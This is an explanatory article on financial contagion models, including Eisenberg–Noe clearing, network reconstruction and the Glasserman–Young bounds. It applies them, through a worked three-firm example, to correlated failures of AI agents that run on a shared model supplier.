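# Network Contagion Models and What They Omit When Agents Change Their Behavior

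## What a contagion analysis is and why it is applied to AI failures

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one institution to others that have dealings with it. When a bank cannot repay its loans, its lenders lose money, and a lender that loses enough may also fail and harm its own lenders. A network contagion analysis computes how far the losses would spread. The analyst lists the firms, records what each owes the others and how much each can afford to lose, assumes an initial loss, and follows the damage from firm to firm until it stops. Economists developed the method for banks. Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to firms that hand decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as moving money or placing orders.

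In a contagion model, each firm is a node, and a link joins two nodes when one firm can lose something through the other. Most studies base their links on debts. If A owes money to B, a link runs from A to B, because B loses money if A doesn't pay. B's exposure to A is what B could lose if A fails to pay or to deliver a service. Each firm has a buffer against such losses, which is its net worth, or assets minus debts. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) calls this buffer equity and explains that it absorbs losses first because a firm's debts stay the same when its assets lose value. A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has a buffer of 10. It can lose 8 and still pay everyone, but if it loses 15, it has 85 left to meet debts of 90 and can't repay them in full.

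Strictly, default means missing a payment, while insolvency means owing more than one owns. A firm rich in property but out of cash may miss a payment while solvent, and an insolvent firm may go on paying until a large debt falls due. Caccioli points out that contagion models often treat insolvency as a stand-in for default. Whether a model does this is one of the first things to check when reading its results.

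The simplest calculation runs in rounds. A first loss reduces the assets of one firm. If the loss exceeds the firm's buffer, the firm defaults and its creditors lose some or all of what it owed them. The calculation then compares each creditor's loss with that creditor's own buffer, and continues until a round brings no new default. The outcome depends heavily on how much creditors recover. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) reports that many studies fix the recovered share in advance, often at zero to see the worst case.

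Throughout such a calculation, the analyst's links and the rule for passing on losses stay the same, and firms do nothing except pay or fail to pay. A model of this kind is a fixed-link model.

### Three firms that owe one another money

For example, three firms owe money only to each other: A owes B 30, B owes C 20, and C owes A 10 (in millions of dollars, say). Each firm also holds outside liquid assets. These are cash, or things the firm can immediately turn into cash at full value, and they do not depend on the other two firms.

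| Firm | Outside liquid assets | Due from another firm | Total assets | Debt to another firm | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 (from C) | 50 | 30 (to B) | 20 |
| B | 5 | 30 (from A) | 35 | 20 (to C) | 15 |
| C | 15 | 20 (from B) | 35 | 10 (to A) | 25 |

All three firms start out solvent, but the quality of their assets differs a lot. Most of A's assets are its own. Of B's 35 in assets, 30 is debt owed by A, so B's buffer is worth its full 15 only if A can pay. C has the largest buffer, but more than half of its assets are debt owed by B. An examiner who looked at each firm alone would see three adequate buffers. The examiner would have to look at the debts between the firms to see how much B and C depend on others being able to pay.

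### From bank failures to AI agents

The modern literature starts with *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000), which models four regions whose depositors need cash at different times. Banks insure one another by holding deposits in other regions, so a region short of cash can draw on one with cash to spare. This works as long as the system as a whole has enough cash. When total demand exceeds the supply, the banks' claims on one another cancel out and add no cash, so banks must liquidate long-term investments at a loss. A crisis in one region then lowers the value of the claims its neighbors hold on it, and a small shock can spread through all four regions.

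Allen and Gale assumed that everyone had complete information. They noted that without this assumption, a crisis in one region could signal trouble in another and create a self-fulfilling expectation. They deliberately excluded this channel to study the one that runs through claims, though the depositors and banks in their model still make choices. A year later, in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) presented the standard calculation for fixed links. It works out what every firm actually pays when each firm's payments depend on what it receives, a task called clearing. DebtRank, a later method, also passes on losses from a firm that has weakened but not yet defaulted.

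Some central banks took an interest early. The review *Contagion in Financial Networks* cites a 2002 working paper from the Austrian central bank, *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, by Elsinger, Lehar and Summer. The 2008 crisis turned a specialty into a large field. Caccioli quotes Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), as saying in 2010 that he had found "the available models of limited help" during the crisis. In 2013 the ECB issued a working paper by Hałaj and Kok on simulated interbank networks, which *Contagion in Financial Networks* also lists. *Models of Financial Stability and Their Application in Stress Tests*, by Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues (2018), reports that many central banks were by then assembling detailed data on who owed what to whom. A stress test calculates how a bank, or a whole banking system, would fare in a severe but plausible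 downturn.

When researchers fill contagion models with data from real banking systems, Caccioli reports, they typically find little contagion from defaults on interbank loans. An analyst who models the failure of one firm's AI agent in a realistic network of debts may well find little contagion too. That result would be somewhat reassuring about a single failure, but it would be almost no evidence about what happens when the agents of fifty firms fail at once.

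Contagion analysis is applied to AI because of the worry that many agents could fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes this argument about banking. Its authors, Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee of the Federal Reserve Board, give their own views. They argue that financial stability rests on the premise that trouble is mostly local, so that when one institution errs, the rest absorb the damage. The premise weakens when many firms build their agents on a shared AI model, because a fault in that model reaches every agent. It weakens further when the agents interact. Agents that share tools or login credentials can pass on a security breach, and agents that read each other's output can pass on a bad judgment.

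Nagaraj and Lee analyze this mathematically but report no measurements. They chose their parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, and they call estimating the real values the central open problem. Their paper therefore gives good reason to take the question seriously, but no basis for assigning it a probability.

### How AI systems can fail or act together

Firms in a network can suffer or act together for four different reasons, which discussions of AI risk often treat as one. To see them separately, suppose that each firm in the ring of A, B and C lets an AI agent handle its payments and investments.

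The first is a loss passed along a link. A's agent pays a series of forged invoices, A loses more than its buffer can absorb, and B receives less than the 30 that A owes it. B's agent has made no mistake. B loses money because A owed it money, and this could happen even if B's agent ran on a different model or B used no AI.

A common shock harms several firms directly, whether or not they owe each other money. For example, the supplier of a shared model releases a faulty update, and the agents of all three firms begin to approve forged invoices. Each firm would lose the same amount if the three had never done business with one another. Nagaraj and Lee's examples of common shocks include a bad model update and an attack that uses a text to mislead every agent that reads it.

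In a common reaction, the agents may all work as their designers intended. A false report that a certain bond is nearly worthless reaches the three firms, and each agent sells. The damage comes from the selling rather than the report itself, and it occurs because the agents judged the report alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in a simulated market, where language-model traders received unanimous commentary that the asset's displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When such traders made up the whole market, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. The traders all had the same reason to sell and didn't need to watch each other.

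In the remaining case, a firm reacts to other firms' reactions. B's agent learns that A's agent is holding back cash, so it delays its own payment to C as a precaution. C's agent sees the delay and holds back what it owes A. Without that payment, A's agent has more reason for caution than it had at the start. Payments have stopped among all three firms, though none has suffered a loss from outside. When such reactions cause losses, and those losses cause further reactions, the loop is called behavioral feedback.

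Nagaraj and Lee have an equation that keeps two of these apart. In slightly simplified notation, the harm done by one agent is

L = aJ + λP + e

Here J is a common shock and a is how strongly it affects this agent. P is the average harm done by all the other agents, and λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of that average that carries over into this agent's behavior. The last term, e, is random harm specific to this agent. If λ is zero, the agents don't influence one another, and any harm they have in common comes from J. If λ is above zero, each agent's harm raises everyone else's, which raises its own again, and the group's average grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 the factor is 2, so a faulty update does twice the harm it would at λ = 0.

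If ten AI agents sell within the same minute, they may all have read the same report, or nine may have followed the first, and the two cases can look identical from the outside. The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty for human groups. Manski (2006) distinguished correlated effects, where people behave alike because they face similar environments, from endogenous effects, where a person's tendency to do something varies with how common it is in the group. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) showed that an observer of group behavior cannot infer whether the group influences its members without already knowing who belongs to whose reference group. Even with that knowledge, success depends on how group membership relates to the other things that affect behavior. Nagaraj and Lee expect supervisors to face the same problem with AI agents. A record of trades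 is therefore weak evidence of why the agents acted alike, yet the right remedy depends on the cause. Giving firms different models helps with a faulty update, but much less with agents that copy each other.

A fixed-link model covers some of these cases much better than others. It calculates only the losses passed along links, so a common shock has to come from outside the model. The analyst can easily add one by subtracting a loss from the outside assets of A, B and C at the same moment and then running the calculation.

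A common reaction is harder to supply in this way. The analyst could enter the losses from everyone's selling as another outside shock, but their size depends on how many agents sell and how much, so the analyst would have to guess it before running the model. The model would then only work out the consequences of that guess. Even this workaround mostly fails for reactions to reactions, because each step depends on what the other firms did in the step before, and the firms in the model do nothing except pay what they can.

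Some of the confusion arises because writers on finance use "contagion" for more than debts. Caccioli separates direct contagion, which needs an explicit relationship such as a loan, from indirect contagion, in which an institution under stress sells an asset, the price falls, and other holders of the asset take losses. Indirect contagion begins with a decision to sell, so a model of it needs some account of when firms sell.

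Models usually represent behavior with a response rule, a fixed rule for what a firm does under pressure, such as selling assets when its buffer falls below a limit. These rules capture part of the missing behavior. Aymanns and colleagues favor models of this type but concede that a hard-wired rule needs careful fitting to real data and can still fail in a new situation where agents behave differently. One such situation is a strategy change, in which an agent starts acting differently during the crisis because of what others do or what it expects them to do. For example, an agent that has always paid on the due date may see others delay and decide to pay last. A rule fitted to its past payments would not have predicted this.

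Human-run banks might make such switches at different times and in different directions, because different people run them. There is less reason to expect this variety when the agents of A, B and C all run on the same AI model, since they may interpret the same signs in the same way. The question is how much an analyst can learn from contagion models with fixed links about many AI systems that fail together, or that change course together during the crisis.

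## Drawing the network of firms, debts and shared AI suppliers

An analyst must first decide which firms to include. A, B and C are an easy case because they owe money only to one another. Real firms also owe depositors, employees and landlords, who are too numerous to each have a node. A common solution is to add one node for the rest of the economy, which any firm can owe money to but which owes nothing back. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (Feinstein, Pang and colleagues, 2017) calls this node society and uses the shortfall in what it receives to measure harm outside the network.

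Subtracting each firm's outside debts from its outside assets avoids the need for the extra node, but Caccioli and colleagues warn that the two methods aren't equivalent, because subtraction pays outsiders first. Suppose B owed depositors 20 on top of the 20 it owes C, and had only 30 to pay with. If the depositors have a node, B splits the money evenly and C gets 15. If the analyst has subtracted their claim, the depositors get 20 and C gets 10, which doubles C's loss from 5 to 10.

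The usual links are debts, which the analyst enters in a table showing the face value of what each firm owes each of the others. The 30 on the link from A to B is the most that B can lose on that debt, and clearing determines how much B does lose. Caccioli and colleagues note that such a table omits details such as multiple contracts between the same two firms, debts that rank ahead of others, and different due dates. It also omits shared holdings, such as a bond that both A and C own. Researchers often draw these holdings as a separate network, with firms on one side and assets on the other.

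Feinstein and colleagues used banks' reported capital as the buffers. Reported figures go out of date, and they note that banks may make their balance sheets look better before a reporting date. Such errors matter most when a firm's losses are close to its buffer. If B loses 18, for example, it defaults with a buffer of 15 but survives with a buffer of 19.

### Filling in debts from totals

Analysts often can't see individual debts because banks treat them as confidential and the law may stop a regulator from collecting data outside its jurisdiction. But balance sheets give totals, so an analyst may know how much each firm owes all the others combined, and how much they owe it. Network reconstruction uses these totals to estimate the separate debts.

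In the three-firm example, the totals leave only one number open. If A owes C an amount t, it must owe B 30 − t, because it owes 30 altogether. By the same reasoning, B owes C 20 − t, C owes A 10 − t, and the debts from B to A and from C to B are each t. Any t from 0 to 10 fits the totals. With more firms, the number of open numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of firms.

The classic way to choose is maximum entropy, which picks the table that fits the totals and has the largest value of −Σ x ln x, where x is each debt in turn. This spreads the debts as evenly as the totals permit. Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstruction methods for networks*, defend the principle by arguing that it adds no information beyond what the analyst has. For A, B and C, the formula gives a t of about 8.

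| Debt | Actual | Maximum entropy (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 22 |
| A to C | 0 | 8 |
| B to A | 0 | 8 |
| B to C | 20 | 12 |
| C to A | 10 | 2 |
| C to B | 0 | 8 |

The real network has three links and the estimated network has six. If A can pay only 12 of the 30 it owes, B loses 18 in the real network, more than its buffer of 15, and defaults. The estimated network spreads A's debt across B and C, so B loses about 13 and C about 5, both survive, and the estimate misses B's default.

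Di Gangi, Lillo and Pirino (2015), in *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover*, cite Mistrulli's (2011) finding that the actual Italian interbank network was very sparse, while its maximum-entropy version linked every bank to every other. They describe the estimates of systemic risk from the maximum-entropy version as too low.

The opposite approach, minimum density, looks for the fewest links that can produce the totals. *Reconstruction of Interbank Network using Ridge Entropy Maximization Model* (2020) describes it as a search for the lowest total cost of interbank transactions. In the example, minimum density sets t to 0 and recovers the true debts exactly, but only because the ring is as sparse as its totals allow. Di Gangi and colleagues report that the method overestimates risk on real networks. Running both methods therefore gives an analyst a rough range, but the true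 risk may fall outside it.

Other methods let the analyst set the density, meaning the share of possible links that exist. *Reconstructing networks* (2020) recommends these methods for building stress-test scenarios. One of them, the density-corrected gravity method, makes links more likely between firms with large totals and adjusts the number of links to match a known density. According to *The Physics of Financial Networks* (2021), it performed better than competing methods in four independent comparisons. *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) shows that below a certain density, the reconstructed debts typically no longer add up to the observed totals.

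### How much errors in the debts matter

Feinstein and colleagues tested how these errors affect the clearing result. They took 2011 data on 87 European banks, wrote the value of Greek government bonds down to zero, and generated 1,000 different debt networks that fitted the banks' totals. The same nine banks defaulted in every network. Other banks defaulted in only three networks, with between one and three additional defaults in each.

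An analyst who wanted only a list of defaults would need nothing more, but the stability is probably due largely to the shock. A few Greek banks had between 64 and 96 percent of their assets in Greek exposures, and a loss on that scale would make a bank fail whatever its interbank debts.

The amounts paid were less stable than the list. For each network, the team estimated the worst effect that a small error in the debts could have. Payments could be off by up to about 2 percent, and society's receipts could fall short by between €23.2 billion and €162.4 billion, depending on the network. These figures assume that the analyst knows which links exist and is unsure only about their size. Without that knowledge, the bounds roughly double.

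Feinstein and colleagues also proved that errors in the interbank debts don't change what society receives if no bank defaults or if all of them do. In the first case everyone is paid in full, and in the second society gets whatever money there is. The individual debts matter when only some banks default. The study leaves out bankruptcy costs and fire sales. Feinstein and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, since they had to assume, for example, that each bank lent other banks as much as it borrowed from them.

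### Why an AI supplier does not fit the debt table

Now suppose A, B and C all build their agents on a model from one supplier, M. The analyst wants to show what A loses when M's service fails. Adding a row and a column for M to the debt table doesn't show this, because the regular debts between M and its customers are the fees they pay. If A falls behind on its bill, A owes M, so the link runs from A to M and M is the exposed party.

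Suppose the analyst estimates that a day without M would cost A 25, B 4 and C 6. A would lose the most because its agent handles the most urgent business. Recording these losses as if M owed them to the firms would add 25 to A's assets and raise its buffer from 20 to 45. A would then look safer because it depends so heavily on M.

The estimate of 25 is also less fixed than a debt, which has a face value in a contract. The cost of an outage depends on how long it lasts and what the agent was due to do that day, so the same failure might cost A almost nothing on a quiet Sunday. M could also do harm while still online, through a faulty update.

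The rule for sharing the loss also differs. When a firm can't pay in full, its creditors divide what it has in proportion to their claims, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. When M has an outage, all three firms lose the service together, and C's loss does not reduce B's. M's own buffer doesn't help, since even a rich supplier can have an outage. But a customer may have a fallback or may switch to a rival supplier, which can shrink its loss in a way the debt table doesn't represent.

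### A node, a common shock or a second layer

M can still have a node if the analyst gives its links a separate rule, under which each customer loses the estimated amount when M fails, regardless of M's net worth. The drawing then shows the shared dependence clearly, and the analyst can extend it upstream, for example to the cloud company whose computers run M's model. But the diagram now mixes two kinds of arrow, so software written for debts will produce meaningless results from it.

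The simplest alternative is to leave M out of the network and treat its failure as a common shock, which takes 25 from A's outside assets, 4 from B's and 6 from C's. A is left with 15 of its own and 10 from C, so it pays B 25 instead of 30 and defaults. B loses 4 directly and 5 through A, which leaves 6 of its buffer. C keeps 19 of its own. The outage destroys 35 in all, and the debts only move 5 of that loss from A to B. This method needs no new mathematics, but M doesn't appear in the result, so if B changes supplier, the analyst has to remember to change the shock.

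Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses a more detailed version of this approach in a simulated market of AI investment advisers. Each adviser's view combines a shock common to all AI providers, one common to its provider's clients, and one specific to the client. This separates a fault in one company's model from a mistake that every company's model makes.

In the third representation, the debts stay in one layer and a second layer records who uses which supplier. Caccioli and colleagues call such layered networks multiplex and describe them as one of the realistic structures in finance. Each layer has its own rule, and a failure in the service layer enters the debt layer as a loss of outside assets. The service layer can also hold facts that don't fit in a debt table, such as what each agent does and how soon a fallback could take over. This representation needs more data,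 and the analyst still has to convert hours of lost service into money. The common shock is enough for a small exercise, but the second layer is better for repeated use because it records where the shocks come from.

### What the supplier data cover

The European Union has the most promising data for drawing a service layer. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the sector. They named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The published list doesn't include the suppliers' customers,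 so outsiders can't use it to draw the links.

In December 2026 the list still contained no company that deals purely in AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Several officials said they expected this to change, so an AI developer's absence from the list is poor evidence that banks don't depend on that developer.

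The United Kingdom has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, all of them companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (Financial Conduct Authority, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had told Parliament in an April letter that an AI provider could qualify (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She added that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly.

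Incident reports help a little in estimating the size of the shocks. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent originated with outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. The total counts reports, so one outage that hits many firms can appear many times, and it covers all types of technology. It can't provide the values of 25, 4 and 6 that the example needed.

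Market shares give a cruder picture of dependence on AI. Kohli cites an estimate by StatCounter, a web analytics company, that one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in AI companies, that three providers took 88 percent of business spending. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard summary of market shares, is the sum of their squares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal firms. Kohli puts it at 0.66 for chatbot use and about 0.28 for business spending.

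The business figure is more relevant, since the public's use of chat assistants is weak evidence of which model a bank uses to move money. But spending is also an unreliable measure of dependence, because a bank may spend heavily on a model that drafts memos and very little on the one that approves payments.

In Kohli's simulation, concentration at the consumer level makes the damage from one compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as in a diversified market, but it does not increase market-wide selling. Counting suppliers can overstate how independent their customers are. Kohli assumes that models from different providers share 48 percent of the variation in their views, so the advisers would act like only about 3.5 independent investors even if all providers had equal market shares.

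The registers have a related weakness because they start from contracts. Suppose A buys a payments tool from one software vendor, B buys a treasury tool from another, and C deals with M directly. The firms have contracts with three different suppliers, but all three products may run on M's model. Tracing that shared dependence requires information about the vendors' own suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that regulators may reach those suppliers by examining how designated providers subcontract, which helps only if the vendor is on the list.

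Even a complete chain of contracts may not show which version of the model a product uses. A vendor may move to a new version without signing a new contract, or keep one customer on an old version after moving the rest. If a fault affects only the latest version, A and C might fail together while B keeps operating. An analyst who can't get version records from the vendors can run the calculation twice, once with all three firms on the faulty version and once with only the firms known to use it, and report both results.

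## Computing who can pay with the Eisenberg–Noe model

With the debts in a table, the analyst can work out what each firm will pay. In a ring, this is circular, because what B pays C depends on what A pays B, which depends on what C pays A, which depends on what B pays C. Eisenberg and Noe therefore looked for a set of payments that are all consistent with one another. They had in mind firms that settle through a single clearing mechanism, so that all debts fall due together.

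The model has three rules. Under limited liability, no firm pays more than it has. A firm's owners keep nothing until its creditors are paid in full. If a firm cannot pay in full, it pays every creditor the same fraction of its claim, or pro rata.

Together, the rules make each firm pay the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

pᵢ = min(dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the total firm i pays, dᵢ is the total it owes, and eᵢ is its outside assets. πⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debts owed to firm i, so the sum is everything firm i receives from the other firms. In the three-firm example, each firm has only one creditor, so that creditor's share is 1. A pays either the 30 it owes or its outside assets plus whatever C pays, whichever is smaller. The equations for B and C have the same form. A clearing vector is a set of payments that satisfies the equation for all firms at once.

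### Why a solution exists and when there is only one

An analyst can start by assuming that every firm pays in full, then recalculate what each can afford. Some payments fall, and the firms that receive less may then have to pay less, so the analyst recalculates again. Payments can only fall and can't go below zero, so they must settle. Ghrist, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks*, trace this result to the fact that a firm that receives more can pay more. Tarski's fixed point theorem then guarantees a solution, even if the equation has jumps.

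The equation may have more than one solution. If A, B and C had no outside assets, each could pay 10 by passing on the 10 it received, but the equation would also hold if each paid 4 or nothing. If A instead has one dollar of cash, it must pay B a dollar more than it receives from C. In effect, that dollar goes round the ring until C has cleared its debt, so the only solution is that A and B pay 11 and C pays its full 10. According to *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (Feinstein and Sojmark, 2019), the solution is unique if every firm has some outside assets and default itself costs nothing.

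When there are several solutions, analysts choose the one with the largest payments because it leaves every firm at least as well off as any other solution would. A court or clearing house that could see all the debts would presumably choose it too. The choice is more optimistic when firms act separately, because the equation doesn't include a process by which they would reach that solution.

### Finding the payments round by round

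Eisenberg and Noe's fictitious default algorithm finds the largest solution. It starts by assuming that nobody defaults, marks the firms that couldn't pay in that case as defaulters, and recalculates. Suppose A loses 36 of its 40 in outside assets because its AI agent pays a series of forged invoices.

1. If everyone paid in full, A would have 4 of its own and 10 from C. It owes 30, so it defaults. B and C would have 35 each, which is enough for both.
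2. With A in default, A pays the 14 it has. B now has 5 plus 14, or 19, and owes 20, so it defaults as well. C still appears to be safe.
3. With A and B in default, B pays 19. C has 15 plus 19, or 34, and pays its 10 in full. No new firm defaults, and the calculation stops.

A therefore pays 14 of the 30 it owes, B pays 19 of 20, and C pays in full. When defaulters owe each other money, the algorithm solves for their payments simultaneously in each round, so it needs no more rounds than there are firms. The rounds show that A failed from its own loss and B failed because of A, but they are steps in a calculation and can't be used to predict when each firm would fail.

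The analyst can also compute the payments with linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a sum within given limits. As Ararat and Meimanjanov (2021) explain in *Computation of systemic risk measures*, the analyst finds the largest total payments such that no firm pays more than it owes or more than it has. In the example, that total is 43. Ordinary software can solve this version for large networks. The method can fail when the analyst has subtracted debts to outsiders from outside assets, because some firms may then start with a negative balance, and the program needs extra yes-or-no variables to handle them.

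Fast computation also makes it practical to search for damaging shocks instead of choosing them by hand. Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, cap the size of asset price movements and find the ones within that cap that do the most damage to banks with shared holdings. They also compute the largest cap at which no bank can default, by dividing each bank's buffer by its sensitivity to the shock and taking the smallest result.

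The same division works for an outage at M, the supplier of the shared model, which would cost A 25 a day, B 4 and C 6. Dividing their buffers of 20, 15 and 25 by these losses gives 0.8, 3.75 and about 4.2. If the losses grow evenly with time, an outage of up to 0.8 of a day, about 19 hours, causes no default. In a longer outage, A defaults first.

### Clearing moves losses and creates none

After A loses 36, its buffer falls from 20 to 0, B's from 15 to 0, and C's from 25 to 24. These declines of 20, 15 and 1 add up to A's loss.

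This holds for any shock to the ring. Every payment leaves one firm and reaches another, so payments cancel out in the total of what all the firms have left. That total equals their combined outside assets, which fell from 60 to 24 in the shock. If the firms also owed money to depositors, the sum would have to include the depositors' losses to balance.

In the basic Eisenberg–Noe equation, the network of debts between firms can determine who bears a loss and whether a firm fails, but it can't make the combined loss any larger. An analyst should know this before running the model, because reporting that the debts did not add to the combined loss would only restate an assumption.

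### What default costs add

Real defaults cause losses of their own, and Caccioli and colleagues describe how Rogers and Veraart (2013) added these to the equation. A firm that can pay in full still does so. Otherwise, it pays out only a fixed fraction of its outside assets and a fixed fraction of what it receives from other firms, partly because it may have to sell assets quickly at a poor price or offer its own debtors a discount to repay early.

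A, B and C hold only liquid assets, so the money they lose in default represents things like legal fees and delay. If a defaulting firm can pass on 80 percent of everything it has, A pays 80 percent of 14, or 11.2. B then has 16.2 and pays 80 percent of that, or 12.96.

| Firm | Owes | Pays with full recovery | Buffer lost | Pays with 80% recovery | Buffer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 14 | 20 | 11.2 | 20 |
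| B | 20 | 19 | 15 | 12.96 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.04 |
| Total | | | 36 | | 42.04 |

The two defaults destroy 2.8 and 3.24, and C bears the whole 6.04 because A and B have no buffer left to absorb it. C's loss is seven times what it was, although C never lent A anything. Default costs also lower the loss at A needed to make B default, from just over 35 with full recovery to just over 31.25 with 80 percent recovery.

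The form of the cost matters as well as its size. Suppose A loses 21, leaving it 29 to pay a debt of 30. With full recovery, B loses 1. Under the 80 percent rule, A pays 23.2 and B loses 6.8, because the cost applies to all of A's assets as soon as A defaults. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) use a gentler rule that makes the cost proportional to the shortfall. If each dollar of shortfall destroys another 50 cents, B loses only 1.5. Few analysts are likely to have data good enough to choose between these rules, so it makes sense to try both when a firm is close to default.

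Default costs can also bring back multiple solutions. Suppose two firms owe each other 10 and have 1 each in cash. With full recovery, the only solution is that both pay in full. With 80 percent recovery, full payment is still a solution, but so is each firm paying only 4. In that second solution, each firm has 5, defaults, and passes on 80 percent of it. The usual algorithm starts from full payment and so finds the better outcome. An analyst who worries about panics can also start from zero payments and work upward to see whether the two answers differ.

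### How much a network can add

Glasserman and Young wanted results that hold whatever the pattern of debts, since outsiders rarely know it. One of their results concerns whether the failure of one firm can bring down a particular group of others. The first loss has to use up the firm's own buffer. Of what remains, only the part that falls on creditors inside the network can hurt the group, and it must be at least as large as the group's combined buffers. The first loss must therefore be at least

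w + W/β

where w is the firm's own buffer, W is the group's combined buffers, and β is the share of the firm's debts that it owes to others in the network. All of A's debts are inside the ring, so its β is 1. To topple B, A must lose at least 20 + 15 = 35, which matches the earlier figure. To topple both B and C, it would have to lose 60, and it has only 40 in outside assets. No failure of A alone can bring down both, however the analyst redraws the debts.

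They applied this to data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. On average, the 50 largest banks owed an estimated 14.9 percent of their debts to other financial institutions, so creditors outside the financial system would have absorbed most of the losses from a failure. A typical bank in the sample couldn't make every bank in a group fail if the group's combined buffers were more than 3.2 times its own. The estimates assume that each bank owed other banks as much as they owed it.

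They also examined whether a pair of banks is more likely to fail because a third bank defaults or because of separate losses of their own. They call contagion weak when separate losses are the more likely cause. Contagion was weak when BNP Paribas failed first and the pair was Deutsche Bank and HSBC. BNP Paribas owed an estimated 4.6 percent of its debts to other financial institutions, and their test would have guaranteed weak contagion for any share up to about 86 percent. The test failed to guarantee it mainly when the pair was much smaller than the first bank, as when Deutsche Bank failed first and the pair was two of the smallest German banks in the sample.

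Contagion is "weak" here only in comparison with the banks' own losses as a cause of failure, which doesn't mean the banks are safe. The calculation treats those losses as independent. Glasserman and Young call this assumption conservative, because losses that tend to occur together make the pair more likely to fail without any contagion. By the same reasoning, if every bank ran its payments on one AI model, a faulty update could make contagion look even weaker, because so many banks would fail directly.

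Their best-known bound is on average losses. They imagine the same firms with the same buffers but no links between them, and ask how much larger the expected loss is when the links are there. If no firm has more than a probability δ of losing its whole buffer directly, the ratio of the two is at most

1 + δ/(1 − β₊)

where β₊ is the highest β of any firm. In the European data β₊ was about 0.43. With δ at 1 percent, the network adds at most 1.75 percent to expected losses. Even if every dollar of shortfall destroyed another 50 cents, the figure would be 4.2 percent. Economists writing for Liberty Street Economics (2019), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the same approach to estimate an upper bound for the whole US financial system, where nobody has a full table of debts.

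The bound is above 1, even though clearing creates no losses, because Glasserman and Young count every unpaid debt. In the example, they would count both the 16 that A fails to pay B and the 1 that B fails to pay C, although that 1 is part of the 16, passed along. They acknowledge that this errs toward overstating the network's role, and a stricter measure would give a smaller bound.

But the 1.75 percent bound applies to an average over all possible shocks, most of which cause no default, so the network could matter far more in a crisis. With β₊ at 0.43, one dollar of initial shortfall can grow into as much as 1.75 dollars of unpaid debt. The bound also rises as direct failures become more likely. At a δ of 10 percent, it allows the network to add 17.5 percent. The formula gives no bound for the ring, where β₊ is 1, because it would divide by zero.

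The theorem allows for dependence between firms, but its proof also requires that once a loss has used up a firm's buffer, the expected further loss is no greater than the average loss was at the outset. This condition matters for shared AI models. Many standard distributions, such as the normal and the exponential, satisfy it, but a rare disaster does not. If a model works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and costs its user 100 on the other, the average daily loss is 1, but once the loss has passed a buffer of 10, the expected further loss is 90.

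### What simulations on real banks found

In most simulations with data from actual banking systems, default cascades are rare. Glasserman and Young cite Furfine's 2003 work on US interbank exposures, Degryse and Nguyen's on Belgium, and Elsinger, Lehar and Summer's on Austria as evidence that losses on interbank loans seldom set off contagion. Additional defaults were also rare in the European exercise by Feinstein and colleagues.

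Upper and Worms's 2002 study of Germany is not on that list. Glasserman and Young cite it, along with Upper's 2011 review of simulation methods, among the research that shows how contagion can happen. Upper and Worms had to estimate who owed what to whom, so their results are also subject to the errors of network reconstruction. Glasserman and Young reach a similar conclusion using bounds that don't require a table of debts, which makes it less likely that the small effects are just a product of badly reconstructed networks.

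### Is contagion minor, or is the model incomplete?

These results are fairly good evidence that contagion is a minor problem when losses pass from debtor to creditor through defaults, at least for banks that owe most of their debts to outsiders and have little chance of failing directly. A supervisor who worries that one bank's faulty AI agent will bring down the banking system through unpaid loans has good reason to worry less.

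Glasserman and Young themselves favor the other reading, that the model leaves out what makes contagion serious. They stress that their results cover only "simple spillover" effects, and argue that large losses from contagion require something more, such as fire sales, a general withdrawal of credit, or a loss of confidence that lowers the value of a firm's debts before it defaults. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in 2007–2009 came from such drops in value and a third from defaults.

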